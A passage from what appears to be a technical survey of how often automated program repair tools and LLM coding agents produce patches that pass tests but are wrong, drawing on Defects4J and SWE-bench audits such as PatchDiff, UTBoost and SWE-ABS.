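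RepairAgent gives its model 14 such actions and a limit of 40 steps. When the model proposes a patch, the system runs the tests and undoes the change if any fail. It may also ask the model for up to 30 variants of a patch and test them. On average, RepairAgent tested 117 patches per bug, compared with about 1,000 for ITER, a neural tool that retrains and retries. For one Closure bug, the model looked up similar method calls elsewhere in the project, found one with a different argument, and used that argument in a correct fix.

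This kind of information should raise *c*, and an experiment by Bouzenia and colleagues somewhat supports this. They removed parts of the agent one at a time and ran each version on the same 100 bugs.

| Version of RepairAgent | Plausible | Correct | Overfitting share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 23 | 21 | 9% |
| No code search | 14 | 11 | 21% |
| No fixed stages to guide the model | 18 | 14 | 22% |
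| Information kept for one step only | 9 | 6 | 33% |

Every removal lowered the number of correct patches and raised the share of passing patches that were wrong. Each row has only two to four wrong patches, so any single difference could be due to chance. But the bugs, tests and judges were the same throughout, which is rare in this literature.

CT-Repair puts more work into diagnosis. One agent analyzes the structure of the code, another analyzes a record of the program's execution during the failing test, and a third uses both. Each has to explain the cause of the bug and describe a repair before the system generates any patches. This was meant to prevent a common problem in which a model keeps relying on its first explanation and wastes attempts writing the same null check in five different ways.

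With GPT-5.4-mini, CT-Repair tests at most 12 patches per bug, against 45 for ReinFix and an average of 117 for RepairAgent. It correctly repaired 19 more bugs than ReinFix and 30 more than RepairAgent. The number of bugs with only wrong patches was similar, at 73 for CT-Repair, 74 for ReinFix and 78 for RepairAgent. The wrong share ranged from 16% to 18%, a difference too small to rank the three tools.

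### Why the rows are hard to compare

Bouzenia and colleagues and Huang and colleagues gave the agents in the table the correct location of each bug, whereas jGenProg and Nopol had to infer it from the tests. That location comes from the developers' fix, so nobody has it for an open bug. RepairAgent was given every file and line that the fix had to change.

Bouzenia and colleagues tested how much being given the bug's location helped RepairAgent by using an ordinary fault localisation tool instead on their 100 bugs. RepairAgent then produced 16 correct patches instead of 21. All 16 of its passing patches were correct, so removing the given location reduced the number of repairs without raising the share of passing patches that were wrong. This is one small test of one agent, but it suggests that giving agents the location inflates the number of bugs they repair more than it lowers their share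 of wrong patches.

Studies also count repairs differently. Martinez and colleagues stopped each run of jGenProg and Nopol at the first passing patch, or after three hours. CT-Repair tests up to nine patches in its first round, and its headline result counts a bug as repaired if any of its three agents repaired it. The agents correctly repaired 390, 350 and 377 bugs individually, and 489 between them. A developer would have to read several patches to benefit from that combined total.

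A repair tool scores worse when only the first patch on its list is counted, as TBar's results in Song and Oh's experiment showed. If the same is true of CT-Repair, its first passing patch is wrong more than 15% of the time.

The shares also depend on the correctness labels, which in nearly every row came from people who built the tool or a rival tool. Of RepairAgent's 164 correct patches, 116 matched the developers' fix exactly and 48 needed a judgement. Ye and colleagues found that 12% of such judgements for older tools were mistaken. At that rate, about six of the 48 would be wrong, and RepairAgent's share of wrong patches would rise from 12% to 15%. CapGen's low share is more sensitive to labelling errors. It patched only 25 bugs, so each bug relabelled moves the share by four points, and Ye and colleagues overturned the labels of two CapGen patches.

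RepairAgent appears twice in the table, with a higher rate of overfitting reported for the better model, contrary to what one might expect. With GPT-3.5, 7% to 12% of the bugs it patched had only wrong patches, as judged by its own developers. With GPT-5.4-mini, the figure was 18%, as judged by Huang and colleagues, even though the number of correct repairs more than doubled.

Stricter judges might explain the rise. The stronger model may also have patched harder bugs, for which passing patches are more often wrong. CT-Repair's results fit the second explanation. In all four model configurations that Huang and colleagues tried, 19% to 27% of passing patches were wrong for bugs whose fix changes several functions, compared with 13% to 16% for bugs confined to one function. If a tool begins to patch multi-function bugs, its overall share of wrong patches can rise even though it gets no worse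 at either kind of bug.

### Three kinds of bug at Google

Results depend on the acceptance test, which differs from one kind of bug to another, as well as on the difficulty of the bug. A study at Google shows how much the test can change the results for a single agent. Rondon and colleagues built Passerine, a simple agent that can read, search and edit code and run tests, and gave it 178 bugs from the company's issue tracker. Using Gemini 1.5 Pro, it made 20 separate attempts at each bug.

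Automatic checkers found 100 of the bugs, and people reported the other 78. Of the 100, half were memory and threading errors, such as reading past the end of an array, and half were order-dependent tests, whose results depend on which tests ran before them. Three of the researchers compared the passing patches with the developers' fixes, with one person reading each patch and consulting the others on hard cases.

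| Kind of bug | Bugs | With a passing patch | With a correct patch | Patched bugs without a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and threading errors | 50 | 39 | 31 | 21% |
| Order-dependent tests | 50 | 34 | 12 | 65% |
| Reported by people | 78 | 20 | 14 | 30% |
| All | 178 | 93 | 57 | 39% |

The share ranged from 21% to 65%, even though the agent, the model and the judges were the same in every row. Rondon and colleagues attribute the high figure for order-dependent tests to a lenient check. It accepted any patch that made the tests pass in the one failing order named in the bug report, so the same dependence could still make them fail in another order. Running the tests in several orders would probably reject many of these patches.

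For bugs that people reported, the check was a test from the developers' own fix, which Passerine never saw. This check was stricter, and far fewer patches passed it. The agent also had less information, since automatic reports usually include a command that reproduces the failure and reports by people often don't. When Passerine failed to produce a passing patch, it had still edited the right file in 53.8% of its attempts at machine-reported bugs, but in only 3.5% of attempts at bugs reported by people.

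In the study, Passerine got credit for a bug if any of its 20 attempts produced a correct patch, which makes its shares look better than those of a tool that returns one patch. But a patch had to pass only the tests that reproduced the bug. In practice, Google would also run its much larger collection of project tests, which might catch some of the wrong patches and improve the shares.

### Results tied to one benchmark

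Defects4J raises a similar problem for the older tools. Durieux and Martinez found that 22 of the 24 Java tools they reviewed had been evaluated on all or part of Defects4J, and that few had been evaluated more than once on any other benchmark. Developers who test each version of a tool on the same bugs will tend to keep the changes that help on those bugs.

Durieux and Martinez ran 11 tools on all 2,141 bugs in five benchmarks, a total of 23,551 attempts. Together, the tools produced passing patches for 47% of the Defects4J bugs but for only 10% to 30% of the bugs in each of the other four benchmarks. They call this gap benchmark overfitting. It is a separate problem from overfitting patches, because a tool can overfit to a benchmark even if every patch it produces there is correct.

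The experiment measured how often patches passed, so it doesn't give an overfitting share for the new benchmarks. It also could not include the four tools with the lowest overfitting shares. CapGen did not run, ACS relied on a GitHub search service that had since changed, SimFix worked only with Defects4J, and Elixir was not public. The evidence for their low shares in the first table therefore comes largely from the bugs their developers had used.

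The counts that Durieux and Martinez gathered from earlier papers include a few tools that were tested on two sets of bugs. Elixir's share of wrong patches was 37% on its Defects4J bugs and 44% on 127 bugs from another collection, Bugs.jar. Nopol's share was 24% in its first evaluation, where it patched 17 of 22 bugs with faulty or missing conditions and fixed 13 correctly, but 86% on Defects4J, which other people had assembled.

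### Fixes that the models may have seen

The Defects4J projects and their fixes are on the public web, so they may be in a language model's training data. A model that has memorized a developer's fix can reproduce it without working out what was wrong. Such a patch is still correctly labeled as correct, but the repair count and overfitting share on the benchmark are then poor predictors of how the tool will do on new bugs.

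Suppose a tool patches 100 bugs in a benchmark. It repairs 40 from memory, all correctly, and 60 by analysis, getting 15 of those wrong. Its share of wrong patches on the benchmark is 15%. On new bugs, where it has no memorized fixes to use, the share would be 15 out of 60, or 25%.

It is hard to tell from the patches alone how often this happens. RepairAgent's 116 exact copies of the developers' fix make up 71% of its correct patches, but copies also made up 62% of the correct patches that Ye and colleagues studied, which came from tools older than the current language models. Many Defects4J fixes are so short that there is only one natural way to write them. When Cai and colleagues gave models only the faulty functions, with no failing test, between 21% and 26% of the patches still passed the whole suite. The models may have remembered the bugs from training, or they may have found them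 by reading the code.

*ASAD* (2026), a paper on debugging agents, cites work that tested for memorisation by measuring how well models predict the exact text of several benchmarks. Defects4J carried the highest overall risk of memorisation, although newer models in the Llama 3 and Mistral families predicted it about as well as unfamiliar code. The paper also argues that a model that had memorised the fixes should repair nearly everything, whereas *ASAD*'s best repair rate on the benchmark was 32.5%. That argument rules out only complete memorisation, because a model could remember a tenth of the fixes and still fail on most of the bugs.

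Another method is to disguise the bugs, as Defects4J-Trans does by rewriting the Defects4J programs so that they look different but behave the same. On this benchmark, *CausalRepair* (2026) reports 289 repairs for the tool it introduces, 200 for ReinFix and 97 for the DeepSeek model alone. The gap between the tools and the bare model suggests that the tools contribute something beyond recall. However, the rewriting doesn't change the fault or the logic of its repair, so a model that remembers the idea of a fix can still apply it.

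Bouzenia and colleagues ran RepairAgent on 100 bugs from the GitBug-Java benchmark. This is a cleaner test than Defects4J because developers found and fixed the bugs in 2023, after the training data of the agent's GPT-3.5 model ended. Of the 19 passing patches, 6 (32%) were wrong, compared with 7% to 12% on Defects4J. For bugs with a one-line fix, 2 of 11 passing patches were wrong, and for bugs with a longer fix in a single file, 4 of 8 were wrong.

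Bouzenia and colleagues conclude that exposure to Defects4J had little effect on RepairAgent. They attribute the drop in correct repairs, from 20% of bugs to 13%, mainly to the new bugs being harder and needing larger fixes, which is a fair reading. But the experiment can't separate the effects of harder and unfamiliar bugs on the share of passing patches that were wrong, and six wrong patches are too few for a firm estimate of that share. The share is similar to the one at Google, where 39% of the patched bugs had no correct patch. The Google bugs came from a private codebase, and Rondon and colleagues chose recent fixes to keep them out of the model's training data.

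### Which differences survive

The drop in the share of wrong patches from the early search-based tools to the agents is too large for labelling errors to explain. For CT-Repair's share on Defects4J to reach 67%, the lowest plausible figure for jGenProg, about 300 of its 489 patches labelled correct would have to be wrong. No check of such labels has found an error rate nearly that high.

It is much less certain how far the share has fallen on unfamiliar bugs. RepairAgent and Passerine are the two agents with results on such bugs, and 32% and 39% of their passing patches were wrong, roughly twice the share for the agents in the first table on Defects4J. Both used models from 2024 or earlier, so a current agent may do better. But CT-Repair's 15% was measured on well-known bugs with the location given, so a developer should still expect a higher share from an agent working on a new bug.

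In these counts, the share of wrong patches did not fall with each generation. It was 26% for ACS and 12% for CapGen, which don't use language models, but 63% for RepairLLaMA. RepairAgent's share rose when it moved to a much stronger model. The agents also didn't reduce the number of wrong repairs per hundred bugs, since most of the agent rows have a score inflation of about nine points, compared with less than three for ACS and CapGen.

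Language-model agents can patch more bugs than earlier tools with a similar share of wrong patches. ACS correctly repaired 8% of the bugs it tried and CapGen 10%, and both kept their shares of wrong patches low by producing no patch for nearly nine bugs in ten. CT-Repair's share is close to CapGen's, but it correctly repaired 57% of the bugs it tried.

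## How many issues counted as solved in SWE-bench are not solved?

When a patch passes the tests on Defects4J, researchers still have to judge whether it is correct. SWE-bench leaderboards count the task as solved without this check. Several teams have audited these patches, and their estimates of the share that are wrong range from about 1% to 20% on SWE-bench Verified.

The best-supported estimate is that 8% of the issues counted as solved by three tools are not solved. It comes from running tests that the projects' developers had already written but that were left out of the benchmark's checks. The true share for those tools is probably higher, because these tests miss errors too. Estimates above 8% depend on newly generated tests and on how researchers count patches that behave differently from the reference patch but may not be wrong.

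### Which tests SWE-bench runs

Each SWE-bench task comes from a pull request, a set of changes that a developer submitted to a project. The pull request contains a fix, which becomes the reference patch, and new or edited tests. According to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025), the benchmark applies the candidate patch and the developers' test changes, then runs only the test files that the pull request changed. If those files pass, the task counts as solved.

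The developers wrote these tests to confirm their own fix, not to catch other people's mistakes. Suppose the museum's developers change the age limit to 12 and add the test at age 15 to the file `test_price.py`. They can see that their code uses `age < 12`, so they have little reason to also test ages 8 and 13. Both of the bad patches from the first section would pass.

Running only the changed test files can also let a wrong patch pass. Suppose the museum also sells family tickets, priced by the same function, and an older file, `test_family.py`, requires a total of 25 for two adults and an eight-year-old. The deletion patch raises the total to 30, so this test would fail. But SWE-bench would not run it, because the pull request did not change `test_family.py`.

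Writing tests that recognise one fix is much easier than writing tests that tell correct patches from wrong ones. *SWEPatchTest* (Wu et al., 2026) measures the difference by running model-written test suites on many patches for the same issue. In the most successful set-up, the suite failed on the faulty code and passed on the reference patch for 59% of 619 tasks. It also accepted every sampled correct patch and rejected every sampled wrong one for only 9% of the 619. This standard is demanding, because one misjudged patch fails the suite. The patch labels also come from the benchmarks' official tests, which may themselves be wrong.

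In *SWE-Bench+* (2024), Aleithan and colleagues drew attention to weak tests in SWE-bench. They read 251 patches that an early agent, SWE-agent, had produced with GPT-4. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) reports that 32 of these patches (12.75%) passed the tests but were wrong. Wang and colleagues point out that this audit covered only one tool and used the full SWE-bench, which includes many poor-quality tasks that the Verified subset leaves out.

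### Running the developers' other tests

Wang and colleagues audited 877 passing patches on SWE-bench Verified from the tools CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands. They ran every available test file in each project, once with the tool's patch and once with the reference patch, and looked for tests that failed only with the tool's patch. They reran those tests 20 times with the reference patch to rule out tests that fail at random. They ignored tests that check only coding style, such as spaces at the end of a line.

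| Tool | Passing patches | Patches that broke an existing test | Reported score | Score without those patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 (8.4%) | 62.2% | 57.0% |
| LearnByInteract | 301 | 23 (7.6%) | 60.2% | 55.6% |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 (7.2%) | 53.0% | 49.2% |
| All three | 877 | 68 (7.8%) | 58.5% | 53.9% |

These verdicts are hard to dispute, because the projects' developers wrote the tests and the reference patch passes them. One of the 68 patches was for Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to store session data in an older format when a certain setting was on. CodeStory's patch passed the tests in the changed files, but an existing test in another file showed that Django's older decoding function could not handle the new output.

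A benchmark can avoid this fault by running all the functional tests, but newer evaluation scripts have had the same fault. *SWE-Cycle* (2026) describes a task on which a script gave full marks because the target test passed, although five existing tests failed in the complete suite.

### A patch that switches off a check

The developers' complete test suite can still accept wrong patches. One case involves SymPy, a Python library for algebra. It does not allow a point to have imaginary coordinates, and it raises an error if someone tries to create one. A user reported that the error also appeared for the ordinary point (1, 2) when SymPy's automatic evaluation was off. Here are the faulty check and the two patches, rewritten in a simpler form:

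```python
# Original check
for c in coords:
    if c.is_number and im(c):
        raise ValueError("imaginary coordinate")

# CodeStory's patch
for c in coords:
    if evaluate and c.is_number and im(c):
        raise ValueError("imaginary coordinate")

# Reference patch
for c in coords:
    if c.is_number and im(c).is_zero is False:
        raise ValueError("imaginary coordinate")
```

The function `im` returns the imaginary part of a number. With evaluation on, `im(1)` gives 0, which Python treats as false. With evaluation off, SymPy leaves the expression unevaluated, and Python treats it as true. The original check therefore reports every numerical coordinate as imaginary. The developers fixed this by explicitly checking whether the imaginary part is zero. CodeStory's patch skips the check whenever evaluation is off.

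| Point created with evaluation off | Original program | CodeStory's patch | Reference patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | error (the reported bug) | accepted | accepted |
| (*i*, 1) | error (correct) | accepted (wrong) | error (correct) |

None of the benchmark's tests created an imaginary point with evaluation off, so CodeStory's patch passed. The mistake resembles that of the libtiff patches from GenProg's time, which removed a security check because it had fired wrongly.

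### Patches that behave differently from the reference

A differential test revealed the flaw in the SymPy patch. Wang and colleagues built a tool called PatchDiff to write such tests automatically. It finds functions that the project's tests call directly and that lead to the patched code. It then gives GPT-4o mini both patches, the function and examples of how the tests call it, and prompts the model to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. PatchDiff runs each new test 20 times with each patch and keeps it only if it always passes with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

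PatchDiff found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches (30%), and 215 of these patches had passed all the developers' tests. On a subset of 133 patches, it found differences for 56, while Pynguin and CoverUp, two general-purpose test generators for Python, found none. Both often failed to produce any tests because they crashed or could not set up the projects.

A patch can behave differently from the reference patch and still be correct, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches. One researcher compared each patch with the issue, the test results and the reference patch, and discussed unclear cases with a colleague.

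| Verdict | Patches | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 22 | 11 broke other behaviour, 6 fixed only part of the issue, 3 included harmful unrelated changes, 2 had plain coding errors |
| Correct | 4 | In 2 cases the reference patch made an unrelated change; in 2 the test used invalid input |
| Uncertain | 51 | The issue did not specify which behaviour was right |

Some of the mistakes were obvious. One patch fixed a bug in Django but also repeated a line that adds an item to a list, so the item appeared twice. Another tried to catch a type of error that the program had not defined. This went unnoticed because no test reached that line.

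One uncertain patch, from CodeStory, was for an error in the plotting library Matplotlib that occurred when saving certain figures to a file. The patch stopped the error by leaving out the canvas, the object on which Matplotlib draws the figure, and the canvas was still missing after the figure was loaded. The reference patch keeps the canvas available. The issue asked only for saving to work, so Wang and colleagues could not say whether a correct patch had to preserve the canvas.

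To estimate the total, they assumed that the sample was typical of all 260 patches. At a rate of 22 wrong patches in 77, about 74 of the 260 would be wrong. Another 23 patches outside the 260 had broken an existing test, which brings the total to 97 of 877, or 11%. This inflates scores by about 6 points (6.2 in the paper's abstract, 6.4 in its introduction). Because the sample is small, the share could plausibly be from 8% to 14%.

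That estimate counts none of the 51 uncertain patches as wrong. Counting them all as wrong would raise the share to 31% and the inflation to 18 points. Neither extreme is likely, but the gap between them shows how much the estimate depends on issues that don't specify what the program should do.

### Missing tests and misread results

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, audited patches from 45 agents on SWE-bench Verified and 44 on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks focused on bug fixes. To generate extra tests, they gave GPT-4o the issue, the code and the pull request's tests, and had it choose where each new test should go before writing it. When an agent's patch and the reference patch gave different results, two of the researchers reviewed the case to decide whether the original tests were inadequate.

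One weakly tested task came from Seaborn, another plotting library. The issue required a curve-fitting function to handle missing values in its two columns of data, *x* and *y*. The pull request's test had missing values in both columns. A patch from an IBM agent removed the missing values from each column separately, then raised an error if the columns had different lengths. The patch passed that test but failed a new one in which only *x* had missing values.

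Yu, Zhu and colleagues also found that SWE-bench misread some test results. The benchmark uses a short program, called a parser, to extract each test's name and result from the log. In one Django task, a test's log entry took up two lines, and the parser recorded the description "Regression for #9362" as the test's name. Such errors affected the lists of required tests for 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Some patches that the benchmark had originally accepted failed once the parser was repaired.

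| | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks found to have inadequate tests | 23 | 26 |
| Patches that had passed on those tasks | 599 | 584 |
| Wrong according to the new tests | 170 | 92 |
| Wrong according to the repaired parser | 64 | 79 |
| Wrong according to either | 176 | 169 |

The last row adds up to the paper's total of 345 wrong patches. On Verified, 77 of the 169 were found only with the repaired parser, so almost half of the errors there were unrelated to missing tests. Similarly, in the audit of GenProg, faulty test scripts accounted for more of the false successes than gaps in the test suites did.

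The new tests rejected 16% of the passing patches on the 26 Verified tasks that Yu, Zhu and colleagues found to be weakly tested. This is not the overfitting share for the whole benchmark, because it excludes the tasks where they found no weakness. Overall scores changed much less. Amazon's Q Developer agent led the Verified leaderboard of December 2024 with 55.0%, which fell to 53.6% after correction. The second-place agent, devlo, fell from 54.2% to the same score.

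### Tests designed to catch wrong patches

Boxi Yu, who led *UTBoost*, also led a later audit that found far larger effects. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) retested the 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-scoring agents on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025, using new tests generated with GPT-5 in two stages.

In the first stage, the model reads the issue, the reference patch and the pull request's tests, and writes more tests for unusual inputs. It then loosens any test that depends on an incidental detail of the reference patch, such as the wording of an error message. Next, a program traces which lines in the same function or class affect the changed code or depend on it. If the tests don't run some of these lines, the model writes tests that do.

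A test can run a faulty line without revealing the fault, so the second stage starts from deliberate mistakes. The model writes up to two wrong patches per task that still pass the original tests. One task required Astropy, an astronomy library, to accept the word "NO" in any mixture of upper and lower case as a marker for missing data. The reference patch and the deliberately wrong one differ in a single condition:

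```python
if v.upper() == "NO":           # reference patch
if v == "NO" or v == "no":      # deliberately wrong patch
```

The original tests used only "NO" and "no", so they accepted both patches. A new test with "No" would reject the second. Before using a wrong patch in this way, the system checks, by majority vote of three language models, whether the patch is relevant to the issue and really behaves differently from the reference. On a sample of 100 patches, the votes about behaviour matched human judgements 98% of the time.

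The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches (19.8%) and exposed at least one wrong patch on 251 of the 500 tasks. The average score fell by 14.6 points, and the top score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, a loss of 83 solved tasks.

All 30 agents changed rank, but this is weaker evidence of inflation than it seems, because only 8.4 points separated the first agent from the thirtieth and small corrections could reorder them. When Yu, Cao and colleagues retested the same agents with the older UTBoost tests, 24 changed rank even though the average score fell by only 0.7 points.

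They also measured how much each stage contributed:

| Tests used | Tasks with a newly rejected patch | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| First set from the model | 190 | 10.3 points |
| With tests for lines not yet run | 198 | 11.3 points |
| With tests based on deliberate mistakes | 251 | 14.6 points |

The first set of tests produced about 70% of the total fall. Using deliberate mistakes added more to the fall than searching for untested lines did, which suggests that many of the original tests ran the relevant code but checked too little of what it did.

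### Why the estimates differ

The table puts the results for SWE-bench Verified in order. The third row counts uncertain patches as correct.

| Tests used | Passing patches checked | Share judged wrong | Score inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost tests | 11,041 from 30 agents | 1.0% | 0.7 points |
| All existing developer tests | 877 from three tools | 7.8% | 4.5 points |
| Developer tests and PatchDiff | 877 from three tools | about 11% | about 6 points |
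| SWE-ABS tests, leaving out 53 tasks | 11,041 from 30 agents | 15.2% | 11.2 points |
| SWE-ABS tests | 11,041 from 30 agents | 19.8% | 14.6 points |

The fourth row leaves out tasks for which Yu, Cao and colleagues found some of their new tests too strict. The last row includes those tasks, using their corrected tests.

The first and last rows cover the same patches, so the gap between 1% and 20% must come from the tests rather than from differences between agents. The UTBoost generator used an older model and wasn't given the reference patch while writing tests. GPT-5 was given it, so its tests could target behaviour that an agent might have missed. The choice of model also matters. On 50 tasks, replacing GPT-5 with GLM-4.7 in SWE-ABS reduced the average fall in score from 19.4 points to 15.9, although each model's tests exposed wrong patches on 31 tasks.

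UTBoost's figure is certainly too low. UTBoost and the PatchDiff study both examined the same version of OpenHands, which scored 53.0%, or 265 passing patches.

| Check applied to OpenHands | Patches flagged |
|---|---|
| UTBoost tests and repaired parser | 6 |
| All existing developer tests | 19 |
| PatchDiff's differential tests | 72 |

The first figure is the fall in OpenHands's score from 53.0% to 51.8%, expressed as a number of tasks. The existing tests alone revealed at least 13 wrong patches that UTBoost missed. PatchDiff's figure of 72 is a count of differences, not confirmed errors.

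Yu, Zhu and colleagues reported that UTBoost found 26 weakly tested tasks in Verified, but the later SWE-ABS paper credits it with only 10, probably because that paper counts a task only if the new tests reject a patch from one of its 30 agents. Those agents may have avoided the mistakes that earlier ones made on the other 16 tasks. The claim that SWE-ABS strengthened 25 times as many tasks as UTBoost uses the lower number. With 26, the ratio is just under 10.

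The way SWE-ABS treats unclear requirements raises its figure. In one Django issue, the requested change was to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, a named setting that must be text. The reference patch converts the password to text with `str(passwd)`, while 25 agents' patches used `passwd` unchanged. All 25 passed the original tests, which used only text passwords, but failed a new test with an integer password.

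Yu, Cao and colleagues count these patches as wrong, and a program that crashes on a numerical password does have a defect. But the issue, as they summarise it, doesn't mention numerical passwords, so the researchers who inspected PatchDiff's results might have called such a patch uncertain. They put two-thirds of their sample in that category, and counting more of those patches as wrong could account for the whole difference between 11% and 20%.

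The SWE-ABS figure also lacks a direct check of how many rejected patches were correct. Two of the researchers examined 100 rejected patches, but they only sorted them by type of error. Logic errors made up 47% and incomplete fixes 35%. As Wu and colleagues point out, running more tests on a fixed set of patches can only lower the number accepted. A larger drop therefore does not by itself show that an audit is more accurate. The 20% could be too high if the new tests reject acceptable patches, or too low if they still accept wrong ones.

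Different pass rates explain part of the gap in score inflation. The three tools in the PatchDiff study passed 58% of their tasks on average, compared with 74% for the 30 later agents. If 19.8% of the earlier tools' passing patches had been wrong, their inflation would have been 11.6 points instead of 14.6.

None of these figures fully corrects the leaderboard. OpenAI's audits and *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) show that tests can be too strict as well as too weak, so some tasks counted as failures may have been solved.

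### Harder benchmarks and newer agents

SWE-bench Pro has harder tasks, with fixes that often span several files, but its tests also come from the original pull requests. Yu, Cao and colleagues applied their method to 150 of its 731 public tasks. The new tests exposed a wrong patch on 97 of these tasks, and the average score of 13 agents on the sample fell by 16.5 points. The best agent had scored only 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 78.8% on Verified, so tasks that are hard to solve can still have weak tests.

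The fall is not directly comparable with the 14.6 points on Verified, because the sample included only tasks where at least one agent had a passing patch, whereas the Verified figure covers all 500 tasks. Extra tests cannot lower the score on a task that every agent failed, so the fall across all of SWE-bench Pro would probably be smaller.

A revised version, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), tries to correct the benchmark. AI agents flagged 200 tasks as possibly faulty, and 23 software engineers reviewed them. The revision also strengthened the tests for every task. In all, it repaired or removed defective material in 480 tasks, or 66%. That count covers overly strict tests, misleading instructions and faults in the software set-up, as well as weak tests.

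Other benchmark developers have stopped relying on tests from pull requests alone. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) describes several approaches. For DeepSWE, software engineers write tasks and their tests from scratch. PROBE adds tests guided by variants of the program. The paper's own system, SessionFarmer, builds tasks from recorded sessions between developers and coding agents, and improves the tests by checking them against deliberately altered programs.

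The SWE-ABS audit stopped at the end of 2025, but agents from 2026 still break existing behaviour. In *TensorBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on a framework for numerical computing, 16.1% of Claude 4.7's patches made at least one existing test fail, compared with 23.6% for Codex 5.5 and 36.7% for Codex 5.4. These are shares of all the patches that could be applied, including ones that failed the task's own tests, so they are not overfitting shares. They do show why a benchmark's choice of existing tests matters, because under SWE-bench's procedure a patch that broke only tests in unchanged files would still count as a solution.

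## Do stronger tests correct benchmark scores or reject good patches too?

Extra tests expose wrong patches that a benchmark has counted as solutions, but some also reject correct patches, often because they require details of one particular fix. A score can therefore fall because it has become more accurate or because the tests have become too strict.

The effect of extra tests also depends on when they run. Running them after repair, on a fixed set of patches, can only lower the number accepted. A repair tool that runs them during its search may reject a wrong patch and go on to find a correct one, but it may also reject a correct patch or run out of time before finding one.

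### Crash tests during repair

Yang, Zhikhartsev and colleagues (2017), in *Better Test Cases for Better Automated Program Repair*, connected their crash-based filter, Opad, to SPR, so SPR kept searching whenever Opad rejected a passing patch. Opad creates new tests by fuzzing, randomly altering existing test inputs and keeping the altered inputs that reach new parts of the program. It generated up to 31,904 new inputs per bug.

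These inputs have no recorded correct outputs, so Opad checks only for crashes, memory leaks and other memory errors. It would miss both bad museum patches, because charging the wrong price doesn't crash the program. Opad rejects a patch only if the patched program does worse than the unpatched one on some input, because large programs contain other bugs. For 53% of the bugs in the experiment, even a correctly patched program failed some of the inputs that the faulty one had failed.

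Opad worked as intended on one libtiff bug. The buggy condition checked whether an image had more than one strip of data instead of more than two. SPR's first passing patches added `&& 0` to the condition, so the code it guarded never ran. That code handles malformed images, and without it some of the fuzzed images crashed the program. Opad rejected 13 wrong patches, and SPR then reached the correct one.

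Of the 321 wrong patches that Opad rejected across all the tools, 248 were for a single libtiff bug. Without that bug, Opad's rejection rate falls from 75% to 41% (73 of 179). Opad also rejected SPR's correct patch for the same bug, because the corrected program aborted at an outdated check that the faulty program had always stopped too early to reach. Yang and colleagues reported the check to libtiff's developers, who fixed it.

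The effect on SPR's repairs depended on which checks were on. SPR's search space contained a correct patch for 19 of the bugs.

| Checks added to SPR | Bugs correctly repaired |
|---|---|
| None | 11 |
| Crashes on the new inputs | 12 |
| Crashes and memory errors, on old and new inputs | 10 |

The paper highlights a gain of one repair, which comes from using only the crash check. With every check on, SPR gained that repair but lost two others because Opad rejected the correct patches for two PHP bugs.

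Better ways of judging the outputs would have helped with only some of the bugs, because for 36 of the 45, Yang and colleagues found no new input that revealed a relevant difference between the faulty program and the correctly patched one. *Validation of Automatically Generated Patches* (2019) adds that memory checks matter much less in languages such as Java, which manage memory automatically.

*Program Repair by Fuzzing over Patch and Input Space* (2023) describes a later tool that alternates between generating patches and generating inputs that might crash them. The tool adds each input that exposes a bad patch to the test suite for later candidates. It therefore searches for counterexamples continuously, but the generated tests still detect only crashes.

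### Tests copied from the faulty program

Tests that record a program's actual outputs can catch mistakes that don't cause a crash, but if the program is faulty, they can also require the wrong output. Yu and colleagues tried to work around this problem in their experiment with Nopol, using a method called UnsatGuided.

Nopol first produces a patch from the developers' tests. UnsatGuided then adds generated tests one at a time and reruns Nopol after each, with a time limit of twice as long as the first patch took. It keeps the new test if Nopol finds a patch and otherwise drops it, on the assumption that the test contradicts the others or slows the search too much.

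The museum function shows which wrong tests can survive. Suppose the tool can change only the age limit, and the developers' tests require a price of 10 at ages 15, 30 and 70. The faulty program gives 5 at each of the ages below.

| Generated test | Is the expected price right? | Limits that satisfy it and the developers' tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 8 → 5 | yes | 9 to 15 | kept |
| Age 13 → 5 | no | 14 or 15 | kept |
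| Age 16 → 5 | no | none | dropped |

The test at age 13 is wrong but doesn't contradict the developers' tests, so UnsatGuided keeps it. That test then rules out the correct limit of 12. The tool can still produce a patch, but any patch it produces will undercharge some teenagers.

In the experiment, 17 of the 42 bugs that Nopol patched had at least one generated test with a wrong expected result. UnsatGuided removed all the wrong tests for only 4 of those 17. This helps explain why it reduced regressions for 16 of 19 bugs but did little for incomplete fixes. The tests no longer detected any regressions for 6 of the 16, but regressions got worse for 2 other bugs.

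Patches that caused fewer regressions were still rarely correct. Without UnsatGuided, Nopol correctly repaired two of the 42 bugs, and UnsatGuided added a third, Commons Math bug 85. The developers fixed that bug by changing `>=` to `>` in the condition for raising an error. Nopol's original patch put this condition inside another that contradicted it, so the program never raised the error. With the generated tests, Nopol usually produced a patch equivalent to the developers'.

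The generated tests also helped identify wrong patches after repair. Yu and colleagues found that some of the tests failed on three of the five Nopol patches that Martinez and colleagues had labelled correct, and manual inspection confirmed that the three patches were wrong. Relabelling them raises Nopol's overfitting share in the earlier study from 71–86% to 80–94%.

### The cost in time

UnsatGuided reruns the repair tool for every generated test. Nopol patched two bugs within about 15 minutes without UnsatGuided, but a run with it on the same bugs generally took more than 13 hours.

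When time is limited, even correct tests can keep a tool from finding the correct patch, because running more of them leaves time for fewer candidates. Wu and colleagues report that in the contract-based study mentioned earlier, larger test suites reduced some overfitting but could also reduce the number of correct repairs. Suppose a tool has one hour and the correct patch is its 500th candidate. At five seconds per candidate, it can test 720 and will reach the correct patch. If a larger suite doubles the time per candidate, it can test only 360 and will return either a wrong patch or nothing.

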